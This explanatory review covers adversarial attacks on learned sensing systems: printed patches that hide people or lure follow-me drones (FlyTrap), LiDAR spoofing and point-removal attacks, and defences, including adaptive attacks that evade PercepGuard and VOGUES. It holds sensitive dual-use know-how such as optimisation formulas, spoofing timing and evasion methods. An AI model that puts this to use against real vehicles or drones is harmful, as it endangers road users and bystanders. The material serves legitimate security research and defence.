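# Decoys and spoofed signals against learned sensing systems, and whether they transfer between sensor types

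## How learned sensing systems work and where they can be deceived

A learned sensing system pairs a sensor with a machine-learning model that uses the sensor's data to identify and locate objects. Cars use such systems to detect pedestrians and other traffic, and drones use them to detect other drones. People can deceive these systems with a decoy, which is an object or signal meant to be mistaken for something else or to draw attention from the real thing. They can also change a real object's appearance, or spoof the sensor by sending it a false signal so that it records something that is not there or misses something that is. Researchers have demonstrated all three methods many times against single sensors. It is much less settled whether a deception made for one type of sensor also works on another type, or on a system that combines several.

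### One car, five sensors

When a camera films a car driving down a street at dusk, it records the visible light coming off the car, and its model receives a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that the car gives off because it is warm. The thermal camera in *ThermRad* (2023), a driving dataset recorded with four kinds of sensor on one vehicle, works at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, more than ten times as long as those of visible light. The thermal camera's model also receives an image, but in this image a hot bonnet stands out and the paint colour hardly shows.

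LiDAR works by timing. The sensor sends out a pulse of infrared laser light and measures the delay until the reflection comes back. Since the light travels out and back again,

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

so a delay of 100 nanoseconds puts the surface 15 metres away, and a shift of one nanosecond moves it by 15 centimetres. The same formula serves any sensor that times its own pulses, including sonar if one puts in the speed of sound. Nothing in it checks that the pulse really came from a reflection. Each return becomes one point in space, and the model receives the whole set, the point cloud. How many points a car yields depends on its surface: the LiDAR in *ThermRad* has a range of 100 metres for a surface that reflects 80 percent of the light and only 45 metres for one that reflects 10 percent.

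Radar sends out radio waves. Most car radars transmit a wave whose frequency sweeps steadily, rather than timing single pulses, and multiply the echo by the outgoing wave. The product oscillates faster the longer the echo took, which gives the distance, and comparing successive sweeps gives the speed. Radar works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. In *ThermRad*, the radar measures range to within 0.86 metres and the LiDAR to within 3 centimetres. Models can also be given radar data in quite different forms. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) offers the same recordings as raw samples, as "radar cubes" (blocks of processed echo strength) and as point clouds. An echo present in the raw samples may fall below a threshold and be left out of the point cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines many echoes, collected from a moving platform, into an image of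 the ground.

A microphone records pressure waves, here from the engine and the tyres. The model usually receives a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Rivera Valverde, Hurtado and Valada (2021), in *There is More than Meets the Eye*, trained a network to draw boxes around cars in a camera's field of view using only the sound from eight microphones. Models for colour, depth and thermal images supplied the training labels. More recently, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcousticBEV*, put 32 microphones on a car roof and estimated distance as well as direction. They counted a vehicle as found if the estimate fell within 5 degrees and 5 metres. Their system's F1 score (a combined measure of missed vehicles and false alarms, where 100 percent is perfect) was 47.7 percent in scenes with at most one vehicle and 45.1 percent in scenes with two or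 three. The system does not identify the type of vehicle, because sound carries little information about it.

LiDAR and radar emit a signal and wait for its echo, so an attacker can try to deceive them by sending a counterfeit echo. Cameras, thermal cameras and microphones only take in what the scene gives off or reflects.

### From the scene to a decision

Light, radio waves or sound travel from the car to the transducer, the part of the sensor that converts them into a weak electrical signal. Further circuits amplify, filter and digitise this signal. Signal processing then builds the image, point cloud or spectrogram, from which the model produces a list of detections. A tracker links detections over time. It typically reports an object only after several detections in a row, and keeps tracking it through a few missed detections. Finally, the planner responds to the tracker's output, for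 example by braking.

An attacker can corrupt this chain by altering the object with stickers, a changed shape or reflective material, so that the sensor correctly records a misleading scene. They can also interfere with the signal in transit, for instance by shining laser pulses into a LiDAR or transmitting a false radar echo. Or they can target the sensor's electronics, using electromagnetic waves to induce a current in the wiring, which produces a false reading even though nothing false passed through the lens. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) describes an attack of this last kind, which induces the signal behind the sensing part of a camera chip.

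*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey, reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. In 41 studies, the attack changes the data before the perception software processes it. In seven, it interferes with the processing, and in six, with the step that combines data from different sensors. Some studies fall into more than one category. A few attacks poison the training data, which corrupts the model before it is used on the road.

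Papers on signal attacks often use the terms "in-band" and "out-of-band", but not always in the same sense. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) counts blinding a light sensor with a bright LED as in-band, because the light lies within the frequencies the sensor is meant to measure. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in an *SoK* on sensor hardware, classify saturating an optical sensor with a strong laser as out-of-band, because the brightness exceeds the range the sensor was designed for. They leave LiDAR spoofing out of their catalogue because they treat it as in-band. The distinction matters in practice because a filter can keep ultrasound out of a microphone but cannot block a false laser pulse at the LiDAR's own wavelength without also blocking the true ones.

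Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that perception errors grow as they propagate, so that a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning and then to a dangerous action. Xiao and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise and that feedback control can also absorb disturbances. Flight controllers, for example, are unaffected by most of the oscillations above 5 hertz that sound can induce in a gyroscope. The two positions are compatible because the model and the tracker stop many errors, but those that get past them do affect later stages. A corrupted sensor reading is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle was misled, and it matters which stage the experimenters measured.

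### Decoys, oddities and computed inputs

A false input can mislead a model for different reasons. A classical decoy works by imitating its target's outline, heat or echo. Making one requires no knowledge of the model, and it would probably also mislead a person looking at the same data. One example is a cardboard cutout that a detector reports as an obstacle.

Other objects mislead a model because they are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike its training examples. The model may miss a real truck carrying an odd load, even though nobody tried to make the truck look like something else. Khan and colleagues classify such cases as physical object attacks, a class that includes traffic cones, drones and cargo on a roof. They note that these objects need not have an adversarial design and may simply exploit a weakness.

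An adversarial input, by contrast, is one that an attacker computes to make a learned model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as a sample similar to the original, by some measure of distance, that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the original input x such that the model's prediction for x + δ differs from its prediction for x. Attacks in the physical world often don't require δ to be small. A patch on a road sign may be plainly visible, as long as people still recognise the sign.

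Most research has focused on inputs computed by optimisation, but real attackers may not use them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. This is only one case, and web pages differ from vehicles, but it is a reason not to assume that deception always involves optimisation.

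The remedy also depends on the kind of input. More varied training examples should help with odd loads, but they don't help with a decoy whose data match those of the real object, because the sensor never picked up the information that would distinguish the two. A different sensor may help in that case.

### What attackers want and how studies score it

Attackers have four goals: to hide an object, to create one that does not exist, to change the label of a real one, or to change its apparent position or motion. Khan and colleagues count five because they separate causing any wrong label from causing a particular one, such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They call shifting a tracker's box away from the object a "move-in, move-out" attack. Attacks on radar can also fake an object's speed. Overloading a sensor, for example with a blinding laser, is a means rather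 than a separate goal, and usually results in a hidden or phantom object.

To score any of this, researchers start from the detector's output. Each detection consists of a box, usually a label, and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to it. The system discards detections below a chosen threshold. Confidence is a score and not necessarily a probability; a model can attach 0.95 to a phantom. Whether a box is in the right place is a question of box overlap, or IoU (intersection over union):

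IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score 0.5, which is a common cut-off. Rivera Valverde and colleagues used 0.5 when they merged the boxes from their colour, depth and thermal models.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is met. It depends on the detection threshold. If a patch lowers a detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.45, the attack succeeds with a threshold of 0.5 but fails with one of 0.4. The rate also depends on how the experimenters count errors that occur without an attack. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 20 of 100 frames, and in 60 of the same frames, including the original 20, once a sticker is on the sign. The success rate is 60 percent over all frames,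 or 50 percent (40 of 80) if the experimenters leave out the 20 frames that failed anyway. The sticker has added 40 percentage points of error. All three figures are correct, and papers do not always make clear which one they report. On an error-prone system, such as a rooftop array of microphones, a "hiding attack" could show a substantial success rate even with no attacker present.

Success also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box tests assume a very strong attacker, which NIST justifies as a way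 to probe the worst case. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while studies of LiDAR and radar tend to assume white-box access. Xiao and colleagues, however, use "black-box" for attacks that need no details of the sensor hardware, regardless of what the attacker knows about the model. Blinding a camera is black-box in their sense because every optical sensor saturates.

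### Combining sensors

Systems with several sensors have to merge their data at some stage. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the options by the order of three operations, where E extracts features, H turns features into detections, and G merges. Early fusion merges the raw data first, H(E(G(data))). Middle fusion, the most widely used approach in driving, extracts features from each sensor separately and then merges them, H(G(E(data₁), E(data₂))). Late fusion merges the detections from each sensor's model, G(H(E(data₁)), H(E(data₂))), for example by pairing a LiDAR box with a camera box if their IoU exceeds a threshold. These categories are not always clearly separated. PointPainting, which attaches labels from a camera model to LiDAR points, is usually classed as early fusion, although a model has already produced those labels. Khan and colleagues,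 who distinguish only early from late fusion, give a formula for "early" fusion that joins features already extracted from each sensor, which Wei and colleagues would call middle fusion.

### Four questions under the name of transfer

Researchers who write that an attack "transfers across modalities" may be referring to any of several experiments, and a positive result in one does not show that the others would also succeed.

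| Question | What the attacker has made | What the experimenters test |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between models | An input against one model | Another model that uses the same type of sensor |
| Transfer between sensor types | An input against one type of sensor | A model that uses another type, with no redesign of the input |
| Joint attack | An object or set of signals designed from the start against several types of sensor | Those sensors' models, or the system that combines them |
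| Single-sensor attack on a fused system | An input against one sensor | The combined output, while the other sensors record the scene undisturbed |

In the familiar case, transfer between models, an attacker without access to the target trains a substitute model, computes an adversarial input against it, and tries that input on the target. NIST treats this as a standard black-box method. It also classifies LiDAR, infrared and synthetic aperture radar data as "image" data, which is convenient for a taxonomy but hides the difference between the first two rows of the table. A pattern that transfers from one model trained on camera images to another may have no effect on a thermal image.

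Testing transfer between sensor types requires data in which both sensors recorded the same object at the same moment. Datasets that allow this now cover a wider range of settings. *ThermRad* covers road traffic. *GO* (2025) contains data from LiDAR, radar, colour cameras and a thermal camera on an off-road robot, and *A2A-UAV* (2026) contains 105,294 colour, thermal, radio-frequency and radar samples of drones observed from another drone.

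Success in a joint attack is not transfer, because the designer has taken every sensor into account, possibly with a separate feature for each. Success against a fused system is not transfer either, because the attack may work through a single sensor. Khan and colleagues found seven studies of attacks on fused systems among their 48, and at least three of those attacks work through one sensor (one through the camera, one through LiDAR and one through GPS). In the GPS case, which Xiao and colleagues also discuss, the system estimated a car's position from GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors, and gave more weight to whichever readings were most certain at the time. When the LiDAR and motion sensor readings were both uncertain, GPS dominated the result, and a false GPS signal was enough to take over the estimate without affecting the LiDAR.

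## Printed patterns against camera detectors and trackers

A pattern printed on cardboard, cloth or an umbrella can make a camera's model miss a person, or misjudge the person's size and therefore their distance. Attackers usually compute these patterns using a model they can inspect, so the patterns are adversarial inputs, though some also work partly as ordinary decoys.

### From altered pixels to printed cardboard

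The first adversarial inputs were digital. Around 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers fail by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. Faster methods followed, including the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. These methods typically assume that the attacker can edit the image directly, as Yan, Hu and colleagues point out in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), but someone standing in front of a stranger's camera can't do that.

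Researchers then turned to physical objects. Athalye and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle whose texture made classifiers misread it, and Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people from a person detector by having them hold a cardboard patch. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a paper on thermal cameras, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) credit the cardboard patch with establishing the practical setting in which the target wears or carries the pattern. Other researchers put patterns on T-shirts and modelled how the fabric wrinkles, or wrapped patterns around 3D models of vehicles so that they would work from several sides.

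All of this work predates 2025 and the models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still use the method. The biggest change is that the simulated scenes in which they design and test patterns are more realistic. For example, *R-PGA* (2026), which deals with vehicle textures, uses a 3D reconstruction with adjustable lighting.

### Computing a pattern

Suppose an attacker wants to hide a person and has full access to the detector, the white-box case. They paste a pattern p, at first just random colours, onto the person in a photograph and run the detector, which reports a person with confidence c. Every operation between the pattern and c is ordinary arithmetic, so calculus gives the effect on c of a small change in each of the pattern's colour values. The list of all these effects is the gradient, ∇c. If one entry is 0.03, raising that colour value by 0.01 raises the confidence by about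 0.0003, so the attacker lowers the value instead. Doing this for all values at once gives

new p = p − η × ∇c(p)

where η sets the size of the step. The attacker repeats the step until c stops falling. Developers train detectors with the same calculation, except that they hold the images fixed and adjust the model's parameters.

A pattern computed from a single photograph tends to fail in the next one, because the person has turned or the light has changed. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the turtle, deals with this by minimising the average confidence over many conditions:

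minimise over p: E[ c(x, p, t) ]

Here x is a photograph drawn at random from a collection, t is a random transformation of the pattern (rotation, noise, and changes in scale, perspective and brightness), and E is the average over both. In practice the attacker draws a batch of photographs and transformations, averages the confidences, and takes a step along the gradient of that average.

Invented confidences for three patterns show why the average matters. The detector's threshold is 0.5, a typical value according to Yan and colleagues.

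| | Near, from the front | Near, from the side | Far, from the front | Average | Views in which the person is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pattern A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Pattern B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Pattern C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2 |

Pattern A is the best of the three from the front at close range but the worst on average. An attacker who optimised for one photograph would choose it, and the detector would find the person again after a few steps to the side. Pattern C shows a weakness of EOT. It has the lowest average confidence, so it scores better than B under EOT, yet the detector still finds the person from far away. Lowering a confidence from 0.45 to 0.05 improves the average, even though the person was already hidden at 0.45. Yan and colleagues partly avoid this by counting only boxes whose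 confidence is still above a threshold.

They also argue that lowering confidence is not enough. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one person, then uses non-maximum suppression to keep the most confident box and discard others that overlap it heavily. If a pattern lowers only the confidence scores, accurate boxes may remain and the person may still be detected. Their objective therefore includes terms that shift boxes off the person and disrupt the suppression step. Another term keeps the colours printable and the pattern smooth. They report higher success rates than earlier methods across several detectors.

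### Universal patterns and search without gradients

If the photographs in the average show many people in many places, the result is a universal pattern, a single design meant to work on people and scenes that the attacker has never photographed. On any one image, a universal pattern can at best equal the pattern computed for that image alone, but the attacker does not have to compute and print a new one for each occasion.

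Attackers without access to the model cannot compute its gradient. They can compute one on a substitute model and hope that the pattern transfers, or search by trial and error. Hu and colleagues do the latter with particle swarm optimisation. The program starts with a set of random candidates and runs the detector on each. It then moves every candidate partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version found by any candidate. This search needs only the detector's scores, but it works poorly when there are too many values to adjust. A colour pattern of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their pattern by the curved outlines of a few blocks and by which blocks are present. This simpler pattern suits thermal cameras because they cannot resolve fine texture.

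### One good view is not a scene

Expectation over transformation (EOT) can only prepare a pattern for conditions that resemble its random transformations. Most of these are operations on a flat image, such as shrinking or skewing, which can leave the pattern facing the viewer. A printed pattern on a real surface can also turn edge-on, disappear behind a fold or cover too few pixels to have an effect.

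Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much this matters. They reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. They then fixed a finished patch to an object in the reconstruction, moved the virtual camera around, and ran the victim model on each view. Their result for a patch is a set of conditions, the "operational envelope":

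envelope = { θ : the attack succeeds under θ }

where θ describes the camera's direction, distance and optics.

Yuan and Zhang checked the method against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Success rates in the reconstructions showed 99.30 percent agreement with those in the photographs, compared with 93.54 percent for flat image transformations. Much of the flat method's error occurs in close views from an oblique angle, where it can predict a high success rate for a physical patch that almost never succeeds.

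They then tested patches in 59 scenes from a dataset of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 images per scene. Patches that worked in the view they were made for often stopped working outside a narrow range of angles and distances. In the driving scenes, the range also depended on the direction of approach and on the model. Versions of EOT that accounted for the scene's geometry widened the range, whereas the usual terms for smoothness and printable colours mainly affected how the patch looked. A printed patch's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the cameras stood, and many older figures come from favourable positions. The study covers flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it doesn't show how well patterned clothing would work on a walking person.

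### FlyTrap: an umbrella that draws a drone closer

Moving cameras make the attacker's task harder because the view keeps changing, but they can also make it easier because the model's errors may affect how the camera moves. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, exploit this in consumer drones that follow a person.

The drone's user marks a person on a screen. A tracker, a model that looks for this one target, then compares each new frame with the marked image and returns a box and a score. The drone steers to keep the box centred and the same size. When the box shrinks, the drone flies forward, which is correct if the person is walking away. In the attack, the person opens a patterned umbrella towards the drone, and the tracker's box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern.

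A simple camera model predicts how far the drone will come. An object of length s at distance d spans f × s / d pixels, where f is the focal length. A person of height h whom the drone follows from distance d₀ thus spans f × h / d₀ pixels, and the drone tries to hold that number. If the tracker boxes only a fraction r of an umbrella of width u, the box spans f × u × r / d. The drone stops when the two are equal, at

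d = (u / h) × r × d₀

For an invented case with an umbrella 1 metre wide, a person 1.7 metres tall, r = 0.5 and a starting distance of 10 metres, the drone ends up 2.9 metres away. (The paper defines r as a ratio of areas but uses it as a ratio of lengths in its proof. The formula holds for lengths, and a box with a quarter of the umbrella's area has half its length.)

The formula also shows why a simple pattern draws the drone only part of the way in. If the tracker settles on one figure within the pattern, that figure grows in the frame as the drone approaches, until the box is back to its original size and the drone stops. To draw the drone closer, the pattern has to make the box cover a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella. Xie and colleagues therefore simulate the whole approach and optimise the pattern over all the distances in it, a design they call progressive distance-pulling.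 The rest of the method is EOT, except that the pattern must raise the score of the wrong box, where a hiding patch would lower the model's confidence, because the drone acts only on tracks with a high score.

The researchers first tested printed umbrellas against four trackers they had full access to. For safety, an operator carried the drone instead of flying it. The operator started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moved forward until the tracker's box returned to its original size. They tried the progressive design on two of the trackers, and every run with it ended within half a metre of the umbrella. No run without it ended that close on any of the four trackers. The paper also reports that all runs ended within 9 metres, but some started closer than that.

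In computer tests on recorded video, Xie and colleagues compared the computed patterns with an ordinary decoy, a printed photograph of the person. A frame counted as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, was smaller than a set share of the umbrella's area and had a score above a set threshold. They averaged the success rate over values from 0.1 to 0.9 for both the area share and the score threshold. With people and places that had also appeared in the design data, the photograph reached 36.0 percent, the simple computed pattern 33.9 percent and the progressive one 53.6 percent, so computation alone brought no advantage over a photograph. The progressive pattern's lead over the photograph was larger with a new person in a new place, at 34.0 percent against 12.6 percent.

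### Three commercial drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, whose trackers they could not inspect. One umbrella, with a simple pattern computed to fool a tracker called MixFormer, misled all three.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 60% |
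| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 80% |

The paper calls the last column crashes, which it defines as a final distance of half a metre or less, though the researchers also documented a collision with the HoverAir. The paper's collision rates of 60 percent for the Neo and 80 percent for the HoverAir represent six and eight flights out of ten. With so few flights, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 26 to 88 percent for the Neo and from 44 to 97 percent for the HoverAir, so there is no good reason to call one more vulnerable than the other. The zero for the Mini 4 Pro is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 percent, and that drone also started six times as far away. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter models lack a check on the tracking state that the Mini 4 Pro has, but they did not test this.

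In an extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues report ten tests with a plain black umbrella, in which none of the drones reacted. Another computed pattern with a similar distribution of colours failed on all three products. Blocking the view of the person or adding a patch of colour is therefore not enough. Neither control shows whether the pattern had to be adversarial. The successful pattern looks like a standing human, so the obvious comparison would be an umbrella printed with an ordinary picture of a person.

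In the paper, the abbreviation TGT refers to the printed photograph. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* wrongly expands it to "Targeted Gradient Transfer" and presents it as an earlier machine-learning technique.

### How weak transfer and success on products fit together

Xie and colleagues tested each pattern on the trackers it was not made for. The average success rate was 13.1 percent for the simple patterns and only 4.0 percent for the progressive ones. The 18.2 percent sometimes given as the average transfer rate is the rate for the single best pattern, the human-like one made against MixFormer. It seems odd that a pattern with such a low score misled three unknown products.

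Part of the explanation is how the score is calculated. If a tracker always draws a box covering 75 percent of the umbrella's area and gives it a very high score, the box passes only the two most lenient of the nine size thresholds, so the pattern scores 22 percent. But a box with 75 percent of the area has 87 percent of the length. With the umbrella and person from the earlier example, the formula then gives a final distance of about half the starting distance, so a drone 12 metres away would come to about 6 metres. A pattern needs very small boxes to score well, but in flight the box only has to be small enough and stay that way. Trackers help keep it small because they search each frame near the previous box and take its size into account.

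The researchers tried several umbrellas on the products and only one worked. An attacker needs only one, but its success rate is that of the best pattern, not a typical one. This pattern may transfer because it resembles a person, and any tracker following a person should respond to that shape. The progressive patterns consist of nested shapes that fit one model closely, which made them stronger against that model and much weaker against others. Xie and colleagues propose a further explanation, that patterns computed on transformers (the type of network in MixFormer) transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks, which the other three trackers use. Their experiment included only one transformer, so it can't separate the two explanations.

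The trackers tested were not new, since MixFormer dates from 2022 and the basic design of the other three from 2018. The flights with commercial products are better evidence that the weakness affects what people can buy. The researchers notified the manufacturers before publishing.

### Training against patterns, and removing them

Defenders can change the model, or they can clean or check what goes into and comes out of it. Adversarial training changes the model. In each round, the developer computes patterns that mislead the current version and then trains it to give the right answer anyway:

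minimise over w: E[ maximum over p of loss(w, x, p) ]

where w stands for the model's parameters and the loss measures its error on photograph x with pattern p. The model learns to resist the kinds of pattern that the inner step produces, so the choice of these matters. *PBCAT* (2025), short for patch-based composite adversarial training, aims at both small patches and textures that cover a whole object.

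Other defences find the pattern and remove it before the detector runs. Jedi (2023) looks for regions with unusually high entropy, which roughly means dense and unpredictable detail, and PatchZero blanks out the pixels it identifies as a patch. A defence can find every patch and still fail to restore the detection, for instance if it blanks out too much of the person. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors and found that accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to how well a defence performed. A much better guide was the detector's average precision on the attacked objects, which combines missed objects and false alarms across confidence thresholds. Training on their 94,000 images, which include 94 types of patch, improved existing defences by 15.09 percent in average precision.

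Some defences for trackers check whether the output makes sense over time. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the boxes from the last ten frames don't change the way a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the results of a separate detector and a body-pose estimator.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

All these defences look good when researchers test them on patterns that someone computed against an undefended model. An attacker who knows of the defence can include it in the objective. If a defence assigns an alarm score a to each image, the attacker minimises

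E[ c + λ × a ]

where λ sets how much weight avoiding the alarm receives. If the defence blurs or compresses the image first, the attacker adds blurring or compression to the random transformations, and EOT finds patterns that survive it. Evaluators call this an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or randomised models held up relatively well, as did those that rely on properties common to all patches.

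FlyTrap reports results for the same pattern design with and without this knowledge. PercepGuard raised an alarm on 60.7 percent of the attacks designed without regard to it, but on only 2.8 percent of those that kept the box in the shape of a pedestrian. Keeping that shape barely reduced the attack's success rate against MixFormer in video tests, from 78.7 to 76.8 percent. VOGUES caught more, raising an alarm on 88.8 percent of the ordinary attacks and 52.4 percent of the adaptive ones. Xie and colleagues still count this as a bypass, because a harmless umbrella set off the alarm more often than the adaptive attacks did, 66.3 percent of the time. That is fair if umbrellas are common where the drone flies, but an operator who could tolerate false alarms from umbrellas would still catch about half of the adaptive attacks.

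*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a step that separates coarse from fine image detail. On recorded videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, it achieved 100 percent against both, and adversarial training alone came close. This is the most impressive result for a defence, but the test was the easier kind, because the clothes' designers had computed them against detectors with no defence. The paper calls this setting weaker but more realistic than an adaptive attack, and it also used adaptive attacks on computer-generated test images.

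Whether it is more realistic depends on the attacker. The 100 percent figure is relevant evidence about someone who prints a pattern from the internet and will not adapt it to the system, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who owns the same product and has time to experiment. Defences for trackers are less developed. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for single-object trackers, and of no method that guarantees a bound on the trackers' error. The one tracker-specific defence they discuss removes pixel-level noise by repeated gradient calculations, and they judge it too slow for a drone in flight.

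## False and missing points in LiDAR

Printed patterns work through colour, which LiDAR does not record, so an attacker has to add, move or remove points in the point cloud. They can do this by shining laser pulses into the sensor, by using a physical object with a shape computed to mislead the model, or by placing ordinary reflecting objects, such as mirrors, where they produce misleading returns. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022), a survey, notes that all three methods can produce the same false points, so an attack that works by one method may also be feasible by another. The defences differ, however, because a sensor that recognises its own pulses can reject injected light but not a real object that reflects those pulses.

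### How a false pulse becomes a false point

After firing a pulse, a LiDAR listens for the echo for a short time. The Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor in most early studies, listens for about 667 nanoseconds, which corresponds to its range of 100 metres. If a pulse of the right wavelength arrives in that window and is stronger than the true echo, the sensor converts its delay into a distance. It takes the direction from where its own laser was pointing, not from where the light came from. The attacker can therefore choose how far away a false point lies, but the point always lies along one of the sensor's own beams. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, express this as

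recorded point = x + e × x / |x|

where x is the position the attacker intended, measured from the sensor, x / |x| is the direction of the beam, and e is the attacker's timing error converted into a distance. On the VLP-16, e was about 10 centimetres for single points within a scan and about 35 centimetres for the whole pattern from one scan to the next. If the sensor reports only one return per pulse, each false point also replaces a true one.

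The simplest attack sends back a copy of the sensor's pulse. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an early experiment in which a delayed copy of a wall's echo produced two ghost walls. This method cannot create a false point nearer than the attacker. If the attacker is 10 metres away, the pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to reach them and the copy takes another 33 to return, so the sensor records a distance of at least 10 metres. To create a false point at 5 metres, the attacker's light would have to leave when the sensor fires, before the sensor's pulse has arrived, so the attacker has to predict the pulse. Shin and colleagues (2017) could predict it because the VLP-16 fires in a fixed sequence.

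### From a few points to a car

At first it was unclear whether a learned model would treat such points as an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo divides the ground around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes the points in each cell with eight numbers, including their count, their mean height and the brightness of the highest point. A neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo then groups cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters, discards clusters with low confidence, draws a box around each remaining cluster and passes the boxes to a tracker.

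When Cao and colleagues injected simple patterns, such as a wall, Apollo detected no obstacle. Their laser could affect only about 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, too little to imitate a nearby car. They then computed a pattern, assuming full access to the model. The method resembles the one for printed patterns, but the attacker adjusts the position of a group of points, within the limits measured for the laser. Following the gradient alone succeeded in only about 30 percent of cases, because the search often got stuck on a poor pattern that no small change could improve. Starting from many different positions raised the rate to around 75 percent. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from setting off at a traffic light.

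*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a later attack that works without access to the model and uses at most 200 stable points. Sato and colleagues estimate that a normal nearby car produces about 2,000 points spread over 15 degrees, so the models detected a car from a tenth of that or less. Some tolerance for sparse points is necessary, because a real car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another also produces few points.

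PLA-LiDAR, an attack Jin and colleagues presented in 2023, could create and remove objects. Sato and colleagues put its limit at 4,200 injected points, and a later comparison by the same group gives its maximum attack distance as 15 metres. Jin and colleagues aimed their laser by hand, and in their moving test the attacker drove alongside the target, so the distance between them hardly changed.

### How real points disappear

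Missing a real car is more dangerous than detecting a phantom one, because the vehicle may hit the real car. Shin and colleagues blinded the sensor with continuous light, but this hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide, for less than four seconds. An attack from 2021 added up to 200 false points inside the box around a real object. Most points from a real object lie on its surface, and the unusual pattern made detectors miss the object. This attack exploits a weakness of the model, since the sensor still records the true points outside the affected beams.

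The physical removal attack of 2023 exploits a filter that many LiDARs use to discard points closer than a minimum distance, where their measurements are unreliable. The attacker moves an object's points into this zone, and the sensor deletes them. The attack removed about 4,000 points from the VLP-16, enough to hide a pedestrian. It requires predictable pulses and a sensor with a minimum distance. One of the newer sensors tested by Sato and colleagues has no minimum distance.

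Sato and colleagues developed an attack that does not require the attacker to know when the sensor fires. It floods the receiver with so many pulses that a false one arrives in nearly every listening window. Because the pulses are not synchronized with the sensor, each affected point moves to a random distance along its beam. This leaves a cloud of noise in which a detector finds no car. In a test with parked vehicles, the PointPillars detector in Apollo missed five cars at once in all 100 frames over 10 seconds.

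### Computed shapes and mirrors

An attacker without a laser can build an object whose surface returns a misleading set of points. They compute the shape much as others compute a printed pattern, but adjust the object's surface instead of its colours and simulate where the sensor's beams would hit it. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes an object of this kind that sits on a car's roof and made a LiDAR detector miss the whole car in 80 percent of cases. The car's own points are still in the data, so the failure lies in the model. A program that only checks whether something solid is in the way should still find the car. (Some designers also shape objects to deceive cameras, which makes them joint attacks.)

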